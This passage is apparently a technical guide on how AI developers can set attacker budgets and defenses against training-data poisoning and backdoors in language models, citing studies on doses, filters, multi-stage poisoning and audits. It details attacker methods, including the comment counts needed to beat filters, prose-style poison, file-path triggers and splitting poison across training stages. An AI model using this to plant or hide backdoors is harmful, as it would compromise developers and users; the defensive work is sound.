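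*The Price of Robustness* (Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, 2004) offers a compromise for planning problems with many uncertain quantities, such as costs and crop yields. A plan that survives all of them going wrong at once is usually very expensive, so the paper introduces a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and requires the plan to hold up if any Γ of the n quantities take their worst values. The planner raises Γ step by step and reports what each step costs. In the example, protection against 4,000 documents costs $0.1 million and protection against 50,000 costs $3 million.

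Bertsimas and Sim also calculated how large Γ, the number of quantities assumed to go wrong at once, needs to be. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, setting Γ to about 1 + 2.33√n for n uncertain quantities keeps the chance of failure below 1 percent. For 200 quantities, Γ is about 34. This calculation doesn't carry over to poisoning, because an attacker coordinates the errors. A defender can still compare how much performance each assumed budget sacrifices, but needs a separate reason, such as an estimate of the attacker's capacity, for choosing one.

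Certified defenses fit this format well, because researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses at each certified budget. A manager can then decide whether the protection is worth the loss without knowing how the proof works.

The justification should state how much performance the defense loses when nobody attacks, since that is the usual case. Researchers usually report the accuracy lost by a poisoned model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also tested eight defenses that try to remove backdoors from trained image classifiers on models with no working backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth wrecked most of the models. One defense lost 1.39 points on poisoned models but 2.70 on clean ones. A developer who uses that defense and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a backdoor should expect to lose almost exactly 2.70 points.

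The three rules work best together. A defender can set the budget from the attacker's estimated capacity, guard against the worst attack within that budget, and report the price. Rough likelihoods are then enough to decide which channels should get the most money.

### Assume the attacker knows the defense

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The same reasoning applies to poisoning defenses, because employees change jobs, researchers publish their filters, and a developer cannot tell when a secret has leaked.

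Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, caught far less poison in one test once the attacker knew how it worked. A defender who had counted on the attacker not knowing would have overestimated the filter when setting the assumed budget.

A secret key is safer to rely on than a secret curation pipeline. Keys such as the random weights that assign examples to shards, or the random seed that decides which examples a reviewer reads, are short and easy to protect. The developer can also replace them for every training run, but can't replace a whole curation pipeline each time an employee leaves.

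Limited access is also a reasonable assumption if the developer enforces it. A developer can list the accounts that can change a dataset, shorten that list, and check the logs. He et al. cite encryption and role-based access control, which gives each person only the permissions their job requires, as reasons to doubt that attackers can reach internal databases. This argument applies only to a company that has these controls, so keeping a dataset unpublished is not enough.

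### What official taxonomies provide

NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, classifies poisoners by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. It distinguishes control over training data from control over labels, source code or the model. That makes it a good checklist for the first draft of an attacker model.

MITRE ATLAS, the nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI systems, is organized by technique. It lists "Poison Training Data" and "Publish Poisoned Datasets" separately, which helps because a developer who guards its own files may still download poisoned data from someone else. The catalog also describes real cases, including Tay and the VirusTotal incident.

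Neither gives a defender a specific budget to assume. They help identify who might attack and how, but the budget depends on the individual developer's suppliers and filters. The training-data summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 don't provide enough information to set one, because they omit how much data comes from each source.

### A procedure for each channel

The defender can set the budget for each channel in seven steps:

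1. Estimate capacity, the number of poisoned examples the attacker could get into the training set through this channel.
2. Find the smallest harmful dose reported for the attacks that matter.
3. Estimate the loss if the attack succeeds, including the cost of repair.
4. Choose a safety factor to cover errors in the first two estimates, and divide the dose by it to get a tolerable number of poisoned examples.
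5. Pick a formal noise model that matches what the attacker can change and choose.
6. Select a defense that reduces capacity to the tolerable number, or one that withstands the full capacity.
7. Write down the remaining risk and who accepts it.

If an attacker can insert fewer poisoned examples through a channel than the defender can tolerate, the channel needs no special defense. If the attacker can insert more, and no affordable defense would reduce the number enough, the defender has to restrict the channel, stop using it, or openly accept the risk.

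### The web channel: 100,000 comments

Suppose the developer uses a curation pipeline like Olmo 3's and assumes that an attacker can post 100,000 comments, all on pages that already have comments. At the 3.95 percent inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues measured for such pages, about 3,950 poisoned documents would get into the training set.

The smallest dose that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments was 250 documents. Dividing that by a safety factor of 2.5 gives a tolerable dose of 100, which failed in the same experiments. A defense must therefore remove 3,850 of the attacker's 3,950 documents, or about 97.5 percent.

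A successful poisoning attack would be expensive to repair. Xu and colleagues calculate that if 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, the first appears, on average, after only 0.4 percent of the data. Going back to a copy of the model saved before that point would mean repeating almost all of the training.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. A pipeline that kept 15.3 percent of pages, as C4's did in tests by Zhang and colleagues, would let in about 11,000 documents, and the defense would have to remove 99.1 percent of them. The number of poisoned documents assumed to be tolerable may also be too high. When Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 410 million parameters, 250 documents worked every time, but 50 worked in 56 to 79 percent of tests. To leave fewer than 50 at the pass rate first assumed, the defense would have to remove 98.7 percent.

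But the attack looks smaller when measured in tokens instead of documents. Each comment has only about 50 tokens, so 3,950 of them contain roughly 200,000 tokens, less than half as many as the 250 long documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If tokens matter more than documents, this attack might fail even without a filter. Nobody has tested a backdoor made of thousands of short comments at that scale, so it is safer for the developer to count documents.

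The matching formal model is Huber contamination.

### Can a filter remove 97.5 percent?

Some filters come close to this figure in other settings. *SAGE* (2026) describes one that starts from examples the defender has verified. It found more than 480 of 500 poisoned images among 50,000 photos and removed only 1.5 to 2 percent of the set. A rival filter removed 1,000 images every time and caught at most about 105 of the poisoned ones.

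*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter for recordings of spoken commands that usually removed more than 98 percent of the poison. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) reports a filter for the stream of files used to train a malware detector.

The table applies each filter's removal rate, along with TraceGuard's average, to the 3,950 documents.

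| Data | Poison removed | Clean data lost | Documents left of 3,950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | At least 96% | Up to 1% | Up to 158 |
| Spoken commands | Over 98% in most cases | Up to 8% | Under 79 |
| Malware files | 95.6% of heavily altered files | 15.5% | 174 |
| Images with text | 98.4% on average | 5.4% | 63 |

Two of the four would meet the target of 100 if their rates carried over to web text, but there is little reason to expect that. Poison made up 1 percent of the photos, whereas the 3,950 documents would be about 0.00004 percent of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's deduplicated one. TraceGuard missed the poison in one attack at every poisoning rate below 5 percent.

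Another weakness of the malware result is that the filter's 95.6 percent removal rate applies to heavily altered files, while lightly altered files did the most damage. The lightly altered files cut the share of malware the detector caught to 86 percent, compared with about 93 percent for the heavily altered ones. A filter's best removal rate may therefore apply to less harmful attacks.

A filter that isn't given an estimate of how much poison to expect can also remove far too much data. In one dataset with 25 percent poison, TraceGuard caught every poisoned example, but only by discarding half the data, including a third of the clean examples.

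The developer can handle comments more simply by removing them all, whatever they contain. Graf and colleagues suggest software that recognizes the comment section when it extracts text from a page, then deletes it or filters it separately. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging newly added user text. Deleting comments loses some useful discussion, but an attacker can't get around it by rewording the poison.

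However, the software has to recognize nearly every kind of comment section. WordPress runs 85 percent of the pages with comments. If the developer strips comments only from those pages, an attacker who posts evenly across all platforms still gets about 590 documents through. If the attacker knows the rule and avoids WordPress, all 3,950 get through.

### How an attacker can answer a filter

Xu and colleagues argue more generally that if a filter removes a share p of the poison, the attacker can submit 1/(1 − p) times as much and end up with the same amount in the training set. To get 250 documents through, the attacker submits 2,500 if the filter removes 90 percent and 25,000 if it removes 99 percent. Xu and colleagues think neither number is a barrier on the web, where an extra document costs almost nothing.

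The comment attacker also loses most submissions to ordinary curation. If q is the inclusion rate before the filter, the number of comments needed to reach a dose of D documents is

D / (q × (1 − p))

To get 250 documents into the training data at an inclusion rate of 3.95 percent, an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments with no filter, 63,000 with a filter that removes 90 percent of them, 253,000 with one that removes 97.5 percent, and 633,000 with one that removes 99 percent. A single Common Crawl release has roughly 80 million pages with comments, so the attacker would have enough places to post.

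This formula also shows that a safety factor of 2.5 adds little protection. The developer planned for 100,000 comments, and an attacker who posts about 253,000 uses up the whole margin.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging a filter by this exchange rate, and say that none of the defense papers they surveyed reports it. The rate is useful because it puts the filter and the attacker's budget in the same units. A filter that removes 99 percent of poisoned data forces the attacker to submit ten times as much of it as a filter that removes 90 percent, although the two percentages look similar.

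The argument assumes that the filter treats each document roughly independently, which may not be true. A filter that looks for repeated phrases could become more effective as the attacker submits more copies. Submitting ten times as many comments might then leave less poison in the training data, so the attacker would have to vary the wording.

An attacker who has a copy of the filter can avoid making extra public posts by testing drafts privately and posting only the ones that pass. If the filter removes 90 percent of the attacker's comments, the attacker needs about ten drafts for each one that passes, which takes little computing. This didn't work well against the quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested, because whether a comment survived depended mostly on the rest of the page. It would be more of a threat to a filter that examined each comment by itself.

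The developer should therefore prefer defenses that don't depend on what the poison looks like, such as stripping comments and limiting how many examples any one source can contribute.

### A fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples

The same developer buys 50,000 examples, 100 from each of 500 contractors, to teach the model to answer users and operate software tools. A dishonest contractor could poison all 100 of theirs. Published fine-tuning backdoors have needed as few as 20 poisoned examples, so one contractor could supply enough without anyone else's help.

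Nasty noise is the safer formal model here, with a small budget of k = 5 dishonest contractors, or 500 examples. An average-case model would be a poor choice because the contractor knows the task, controls both the question and the answer, and doesn't depend on a crawler to collect the poisoned examples.

For tool use, the developer can get a guarantee by putting each contractor's examples in a separate shard and having the models trained on those shards vote before each action. The software carries out an action only if it wins by at least 11 votes, which is enough to withstand five dishonest contractors. This rule should block few calls, because leads were typically far larger in Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, which also used 500 shards of 100 examples. However, models might agree less often when each is trained on a single contractor's examples.

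The number 5 refers to people, so it is meaningless if one person can open six accounts. The guarantee depends on the developer verifying identities, capping each contractor at 100 examples, and preventing contractors from editing anything after delivery.

The vote doesn't protect ordinary conversation, so the developer could have a reviewer read 10 random examples from each contractor there and reject the whole batch if any is poisoned. If the reviewer always recognizes poison, a contractor who plants 20 poisoned examples escapes detection about 10 percent of the time. Four contractors who plant five each all escape about 12 percent of the time. Splitting the work barely helps them, but even a 10 percent chance of escape is too high if the loss would be severe.

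Review does little against poison that looks correct, such as the ordinary-looking answers that Draganov and colleagues used. The developer should record this remaining risk.

### Insiders need a separate model

An employee who can edit the finished dataset could poison all 50,000 examples. If the developer put this employee in the same attacker model as the contractors, the assumed budget would rise to 100 percent of the data and every statistical defense would look useless.

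An insider attack is better measured by the number of people who would have to cooperate. The developer can assume one dishonest insider and design the process so that no one can alter training data alone. A second employee approves each change, and the training software accepts only files whose cryptographic hashes match the reviewed versions. Someone outside the data team keeps the logs.

The formal model is then nasty noise in which one person can corrupt any number of examples. The remaining risk is that two employees conspire or that one person uses two accounts. Guarding against an employee who can change the training code instead of the data requires different controls.

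Good records also simplify recovery. Xu and colleagues note that rolling back a model is easy when all the poison came from one known source, because the developer knows which saved copy predates the poison. For fine-tuning, the developer could save a copy of the model before adding each supplier's data.

### Attackers who use more than one stage

These budgets treat each channel separately, which can be a serious mistake. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tests an attack that poisons both the fine-tuning and the preference training data. The poison was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase.

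For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4 percent of the refusal examples in fine-tuning (about 180) had no effect after clean preference training. Poisoning 0.5 percent of them (about 22) and 1 percent of the preference pairs made the attack succeed every time. Anyone who tested the fine-tuning stage alone would have concluded that 180 poisoned examples were harmless.

In this case, poisoning only the preference data, at 1.5 percent of pairs, gave 92.8 percent success, so the fine-tuning poison helped but wasn't essential. The comparison also adds percentages of two different datasets, so the split attack and the single-stage attack may not have used the same number of examples.

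The results are more worrying for a different training method, in which the developer trains a reward model to imitate people's preferences and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Poisoning either 5 percent of the preference data or 2 percent of the refusal examples had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, though not in the smallest. The paper calls this the "single-attacker illusion".

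That name can mislead, because the strong results came from a single attacker who used the same trigger at both stages. When two attackers used different triggers without coordinating, the effects didn't combine in the same way, and the later poison dominated. One person or group with access to two stages is therefore a greater danger than unrelated attackers who happen to target the same model.

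The budget for one stage should therefore depend on what the same attacker could do at the other stages. In the hypothetical pipeline, the developer could bar the 500 fine-tuning contractors from also rating answers. If that is impractical, each person's budget should cover both stages, and the developer should test poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned ratings together.

Preference training, the later stage, deserves the stricter control. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals and 0.5 percent of the preference pairs gave only 60.8 percent success, while a split with less poison in fine-tuning and more in preference training reached 100 percent. Preference training can't be relied on to remove earlier backdoors unless its own data is clean, so that data needs at least as much protection as the fine-tuning data.

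Adding a training stage can help the defender. In a pipeline with both kinds of preference training, a clean first round suppressed the backdoor planted during fine-tuning so well that poisoned rewards couldn't restore it. When a program checks the answers in reinforcement learning, this attacker has no preference labels to flip.

### Raise assumed volume first

An assumed attacker budget that was reasonable last year may be too low now because AI tools make attacks cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

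The NCSC's account of recent attacks fits that forecast. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the agency has seen a sharp increase since September in attacks that use AI agents. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

This evidence is about break-ins, so it is only a rough analogy for data poisoning. Still, posting comments on thousands of websites is repetitive work that agents can do with little human effort. The developer should therefore raise the assumed number of comments before assuming that attackers have invented better poison. At 1,000,000 comments, about 39,500 poisoned documents would get into the training data, and a defense would have to remove 99.75 percent of them to leave 100. No content filter discussed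 here comes close to that rate, which is another reason to strip comments altogether.

The NCSC also said current AI attacks are easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. A million comments posted in a few weeks would probably be easy to detect too, so comparing crawls from different months could help reveal them for now.

The case for holding assumed skill constant has weakened since then. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw.

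Hacking skill matters little to an attacker who posts comments, but it could let an outsider steal an employee's account and edit the same files the employee can. The developer should therefore assume a more skilled attacker for any channel that depends on keeping people out, and plan for one stolen account as well as one dishonest employee. The rule that two people must approve each change covers both cases, provided that an intruder can't use one stolen account to both make and approve a change.

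### The written justification

A written justification lets someone else check the assumptions and see which ones have gone out of date. For the hypothetical developer, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Plant a backdoor. We exclude general damage, which would take millions of documents. |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows our filters and training methods, but not our random seeds. |
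| Web budget | 100,000 comments at 3.95% inclusion, or 3,950 documents. Stress case: 1,000,000 comments, or 39,500 documents. |
| Web target | At most 100 documents left, against a known harmful dose of 250. This requires 97.5% removal, or 99.75% in the stress case. |
| Web defense | Strip comments on all platforms and flag new user text between crawls. Formal model: Huber contamination. |
| Fine-tuning | Up to 5 dishonest contractors of 500, with 100 examples each. Formal model: nasty noise. We verify identities, review 10 examples per contractor, and require a lead of 11 votes for tool use. |
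| Insiders | One dishonest employee or one stolen account, with no limit on examples. Two people approve every change, and hashes protect reviewed files. |
| Combined stages | No contractor supplies both fine-tuning and preference data. We test poison at both stages together. |
| Price | Loss of useful comments, review of 5,000 examples, and a delay before each tool call. |
| Remaining risk | State publishers, two insiders working together, poison that looks correct to reviewers, and a backdoor in the pretrained model that affects every vote. The head of security accepts these risks. |
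| Review | Before each training run, and whenever new evidence changes a dose or an inclusion rate by a factor of two. |

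## Testing the chosen attacker model and revising it

The numbers in a written justification are estimates, mostly drawn from other people's models and data. A developer can check many of them before a large training run by attacking its own pipeline with harmless poison. It can test the capacity estimate by inserting marked comments into stored web pages, but it has to train some models to check the harmful dose.

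### Planting harmless poison at several doses

The developer should plant a behavior that is easy to measure and useless to an attacker, such as switching from English to German after a random string. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior partly because a model's general ability hardly affects the measurement. Compliance with harmful requests would have been harder to measure during pretraining, because a model complies anyway until safety training teaches it to refuse. The developer should keep the test models and their data away from the real training run.

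The developer who expects 3,950 poisoned comments to pass curation and wants a defense to leave at most 100 could test this on small models. It could train them with 25, 50, 100, 250, 1,000, 3,950 and four times 3,950 poisoned comments, plot the attack's success against the count, and then repeat the runs with the defense on. If the defense removes 97.5 percent of the poison, the attack should need about 40 times as many poisoned comments to reach the same success. If the increase is smaller, the defense may be removing less than expected or missing the most effective examples.

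Testing several numbers of poisoned examples is important because an attack's success rate can rise steeply with the number, and a developer who tested only a small number could conclude that the attack was weak. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples, it gives a success rate of about 19 percent with 10 poisoned examples, 61 percent with 20 and 80 percent with 30.

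The small test runs should use the same number of poisoned documents as the full training run, not the same share. If the developer cut both the corpus and the poison to a twentieth, 100 poisoned documents would become five, and the test would probably find nothing.

Each document count also needs several runs, because whether a backdoor works depends partly on chance. If three runs all fail, the true chance of success could be as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ten failures lower that limit to 26 percent, and 30 to about 10 percent. The finding that 100 documents fail comes from 24 runs by Souly and colleagues. Even if we treat those as repeats of one experiment, the backdoor could succeed up to 12 percent of the time.

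Small training runs use little enough compute to make this testing practical. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens uses about as much as 470 runs of a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion. Testing seven counts ten times each, with and without the defense, would take 140 small runs, or less than a third of the compute for the large run.

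The way the tester writes the poison can matter as much as the number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of document. One imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a software update note saying that a certain file path now calls for that command. In most configurations, the prose documents worked much better after post-training. A test that used only imitation conversations would have underestimated the attack.

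The attacker's position determines which poisoning rates are worth testing. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research tests rates of 5 percent or less, which suits an outsider who has to stay hidden. Someone who builds and releases a model can poison all of its training data, so a developer who starts from a downloaded model should also test very high rates.

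### What small runs can predict

Small runs are best for comparisons, such as whether one filter removes more poison than another or whether prose works better than imitation conversations. They are less reliable for predicting how much poison would harm a much larger model. The gibberish backdoor took about the same number of documents at every model size tested, but Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor worked much better in larger models given the same amount of poison.

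Some behaviors may not appear in small models. In *ToxScreen*, backdoors that disabled refusals succeeded 72 to 82 percent of the time in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but stayed weak in models with 4 billion or fewer. A developer should test at least three sizes. If the success rate rises with size, the rate in the smallest model is a minimum for the full-size model.

Testing a larger model takes less compute if training resumes from a saved copy. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, adding poison for as few as 100 of the full 143,000 training steps. They also trained copies saved early, midway and near the end of training on ten batches made entirely of poison. With the learning rate held constant, the backdoor worked well in all three after about four batches, so the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference.

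However, four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents that worked when spread through a whole run. Packing poisoned examples together makes each one less effective, so this shortcut can overestimate how many an attacker needs. It is better for comparing attacks than for deciding how many poisoned examples are safe to allow.

Predicting damage to general quality is harder still, because the exponent in Halder and colleagues' power law changes with model size and during training. Suppose a developer measures the damage at 1 percent poison and wants to estimate it at 0.01 percent. The damage should be 1,000 times smaller if the exponent is 1.5 but only about 250 times smaller if it is 1.2, so an error of 0.3 in the exponent makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about four.

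### The never-poisoned control and other comparisons

If a model scores two points lower after a defense is applied, the drop may come from removing the backdoor, or the defense may lower every model's score by that much. To find out which, the developer needs to apply the same defense to a matched model that was never poisoned.

In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues call this model a twin. It has the same design, training schedule and random seed as the poisoned model, but is trained on the original examples instead of the poisoned ones. The developer applies the same defense to both models and measures their accuracy before and after. A twin is easy to build in a planted test, because the developer knows which examples are poisoned. However, the researchers' benchmark software would not run without poison, so most of their twins had up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000, too few to create a working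 backdoor.

In one test, a defense that retrains the model on clean data lowered the accuracy of the poisoned models by 1.01 percentage points and that of their unpoisoned twins by only 0.13. The 0.88-point difference may not be due to removing the backdoor, since the poisoned models also started about two points lower.

The twin has to share the training schedule because a small mismatch can reverse the result. BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, trains its models for 100 epochs (passes through the data). For three of its 16 attacks, the learning rate was not due to fall until epoch 100, so it never fell and the models were undertrained. Defenses that retrain the model then improved these models' accuracy by completing their training.

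For one of these attacks, three such defenses raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defenses lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.78 points. Xu and colleagues also read 48 papers proposing defenses. In two of them, the claim that the defense did not lower accuracy depended on the faulty schedule.

The twin also shows whether the trigger has any effect without the poison. Hu and colleagues gave clean models prompts containing the trigger, and the models never produced the attacker's command. They also gave the poisoned models the same tasks without the trigger, sometimes with a neutral phrase in its place, and the command appeared in at most 0.06 percent of answers. The test prompts covered topics that were not in the poison, so the models could not succeed just by repeating memorized documents.

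It is also useful to test phrases that resemble the trigger. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models, a phrase similar to the trigger left the normal behavior intact 93 percent of the time. A backdoor that responds to many similar phrases is easier for an auditor to find by accident, but later training can make it more precise. In Pythia, concentrated poisoning made the model respond to some similar phrases, and further clean training soon eliminated most of those responses.

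Finally, someone who knows how the defense works has to attack it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that only about 58 percent considered an attacker who adapts to the defense. More than 73 percent of the defenses had been tested on the small image datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 percent on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photos.

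The researchers then ran about 2,800 experiments of their own. On ImageNet-1K, only one defense stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, still succeeded 93.8 percent of the time against one defense. A defense that stops adaptive attacks may still fail against simple ones, so developers should test against both.

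For the web channel, the developer could give a colleague the comment-stripping software and ask them to get 250 test comments past it. The colleague might find a kind of comment section that the software doesn't recognize and that random test comments could have missed.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks meant to make an image classifier mislabel one particular photo. The attacker knew the training data and the model's design, and could make tiny changes to 1 percent of the training images without changing their labels, but could not alter the target photo.

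One experiment tested attacks meant to make a model assign each of the nine wrong labels to 100 photos of planes from CIFAR-10, with eight training runs for each combination of photo and label. The attacks succeeded in 78.94 percent of runs on average, but success varied widely among the 900 combinations. The attack succeeded in every run for 58.67 percent of them and in fewer than 40 percent of runs for 17.44 percent.

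The researchers suspected that photos a clean model finds easy to classify are hard to poison. To measure this, they trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and recorded every model's prediction after every epoch. A photo's score, called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of those 4,000 predictions that were correct:

EPA = correct predictions / (models × epochs)

A developer can calculate this score without running an attack. In each of the ten categories, the researchers attacked the 50 photos with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. They ran the attack eight times on each photo for each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 72,000 attacks. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on high-scoring photos and 93.83 percent on low-scoring ones.

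The difference may be partly an artifact, because a clean model already gets some low-scoring photos wrong. In a later analysis, the researchers removed the 1,135 combinations, out of 9,000, in which the clean model already gave the attacker's chosen label. It isn't clear that they also removed these cases from the main comparison. If they didn't, each one would count as a successful attack. This is another reason to compare every result with a clean model.

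The amount of poison an attacker needed depended on whether the target was easy or hard. In a smaller test with ten photos of each kind, poisoning 0.1 percent of the data succeeded 70 percent of the time on easy targets, while poisoning 5 percent, fifty times as much, succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on hard ones. A defender who measures the amount needed on randomly chosen targets could therefore overestimate how much an attacker needs for the easiest ones.

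The finished model's confidence was a poor guide to which photos were vulnerable. Vulnerability depended more on how steadily clean models had classified a photo throughout training, which EPA measures. In one comparison, the model was more than 99 percent confident about both groups of photos, but the attack succeeded 46.8 percent of the time on the group with higher EPA and 90.5 percent of the time on the group with lower EPA.

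When the correct label is unknown, a developer can instead use the share of predictions that went to the most common label. A developer can also measure the smallest single training step that would make a clean model give the attacker's label. This helps show which wrong label is easiest to produce, though it ranked the labels incorrectly for some categories, including horses.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, since success on easy ones exaggerates what an attack can do. That makes sense for an attacker who needs one particular result, such as approval of their own loan. An attacker who would accept any of a thousand targets will pick an easy one, so a defender should report results for both hard and easy targets. The researchers suggest protecting the most vulnerable inputs with manual checks, certified defenses, or a comparison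 of several models' answers.

The evidence for EPA is limited. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for the main attack and −0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories with only 500 training images each, the pattern sometimes reversed. In one test, the attack succeeded in 65.6 percent of attempts against photos with high EPA scores and 25 percent against those with low scores.

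The study also leaves out backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger. To try a similar approach for belief manipulation in a language model, a developer could ask several clean models the same questions at different points in training and note where the answers keep changing. Those topics might be the easiest to poison, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Signs that the assumed attacker is too weak

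The clearest sign that the attacker model needs revising is an attack that succeeds well below the assumed budget, with fewer poisoned examples than the defense is expected to miss. If 50 test comments plant a backdoor, a plan that tolerates 100 isn't safe, even if the estimate of 3,950 is right. Another sign is a defense that stops only attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Suppose a company is building a coding agent and assumes that a poisoner will plant fake chatbot conversations that use a rare string as the trigger. It adds a filter that removes web pages formatted like chatbot conversations. In its tests, the filter removes all the poison and the backdoor never appears.

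Hu and colleagues' results show what this company would have missed. Poison written as ordinary prose has no conversation format for the filter to find. File paths containing a company's name also worked far better as triggers than the rare string, even when those paths had never appeared in the poison, so an employee could activate the backdoor just by asking for help with a file.

The company may have assumed the right number of documents, but it wrongly assumed that the attacker would use one style of writing and would have to insert the trigger later. It should correct those two assumptions in its attacker model and repeat the test before it considers assuming more documents.

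### Signs that the assumed attacker is too strong

An attacker model is probably too strong if the defense lowers accuracy without stopping any attacker the developer can plausibly name. Another warning sign is a defense whose certified limit on poisoned examples is smaller than the number of examples one contractor normally handles. A third is spending so much on the defense that no money is left to close an easier route, such as shared accounts that can edit the training files.

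Suppose a company takes its own photos and pays contractors to label them. Each contractor labels 300. The contractors can't edit the photos, and the company uses hashes to check that nobody else has. To be cautious, the company still assumes that an attacker can replace whole examples, so it splits the data into 50 shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

If the task resembles CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's results suggest an accuracy of about 70 percent and a certified budget of nine changes, far below the 300 labels that one contractor supplies. If the company instead assumes a weaker attacker who can change only labels, it can use 1,000 shards and expect an accuracy of about 89 percent and a certified budget of 392, which is enough to cover all the labels from one dishonest contractor.

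The company can assume a weaker attacker here because contractors have no way to change the photos. The accuracy problems and engineering time that come with the stronger assumption would not justify the change on their own. The company could put the engineering time it saves into the hash checks, since the new guarantee depends on them.

### Auditing the finished model

Developers can't always verify that training data is free of poison. Nobody can read billions of web pages, and a developer who downloads a pretrained model may never see the data it was trained on. Auditors can still find harmful behavior in the finished model without knowing which examples caused it or how those examples got into the training data.

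Ordinary safety tests find some backdoors because the planted behavior also appears without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, 8- and 12-billion-parameter models with a backdoor meant to disable refusals complied with 23 to 45 percent of harmful requests that had no trigger. A developer who saw that would probably not release the model, even without knowing it had been poisoned.

Audits can also find triggers that occur in normal work. Suppose one in every 1,000 realistic tasks contains a file path that activates Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, which ran the command about half the time on a single try. An audit of 10,000 tasks would include about ten such paths, so the command would almost certainly run at least once. The auditor should test the finished agent, since that backdoor became much more visible after fine-tuning. The same audit would probably not include a trigger made of ten unusual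 punctuation marks.

Some tools, such as Neural Cleanse for image classifiers, try to reconstruct an unknown trigger. In Xu and colleagues' tests for *TARE*, Neural Cleanse raised an alarm on 16 of 50 twin models that had no working backdoor. At that 32 percent false-alarm rate, if 1 percent of models have a backdoor and the tool catches all of them, only about 3 percent of its alarms are real. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of poisoning. The developer can run the same audit on clean models to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

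Conditional backdoors are the hardest to find, but audits can miss simpler attacks too. An automated auditor barely distinguished Draganov and colleagues' poisoned models from a clean one, even when the hidden preference needed no trigger. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the attacker failed, and the developer shouldn't use it to justify assuming a smaller attacker budget.

### When to revise the attacker model

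The developer should recalculate its budgets when new evidence changes one of the inputs. The web examples in the table start from 100,000 comments, an inclusion rate of 3.95 percent and a tolerable dose of 100 documents.

| Event | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New inclusion measurement | Estimated capacity | At 8% inclusion, 8,000 comments get in, and the defense must remove 98.75% instead of 97.5% |
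| Lower published dose | Tolerable number of documents | If 50 documents can do harm, a safety factor of 2.5 leaves 20, and the defense must remove 99.5% |
| New data source | List of channels | A crawler that starts running scripts can collect pages that it used to store as blank |
| Confirmed incident | Any assumption the attack contradicts | An attacker inserts 6,000 documents when the developer assumed at most 3,950 |

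Recent research gives examples of the first two. After Graf and colleagues measured how often web comments survive curation, a developer whose attacker model covered Wikipedia edits but not comments would have had to add comments. The 250-document result undermined plans based on the assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus.

The developer should record a separate dose for each behavior and training stage. If a different behavior needs a higher dose, as Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor does, the gibberish backdoor is still as easy to plant, so the developer shouldn't assume a weaker attacker for it.

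Changes inside the company can also require revising the attacker model. A new learning rate can change the harmful dose severalfold, and a new quality filter can change the inclusion rate. The developer should repeat the relevant small test before using either in a full training run.

After a confirmed incident, the developer should find out which channel the attacker used, how many examples got in and how long they went unnoticed. The number found is a minimum, because the attacker may have inserted others. An incident at another company matters if both use the same supplier or web crawl. A year without incidents is much less informative, since a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses it.

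A developer should lower a budget only when it has evidence about the attacker's access, such as a test showing that a channel is now closed. If the developer removes every comment section and an informed tester can't get marked text through, it can reduce the budget for comments. It should keep the old estimate on file, because a change to the extraction software could reopen the channel.
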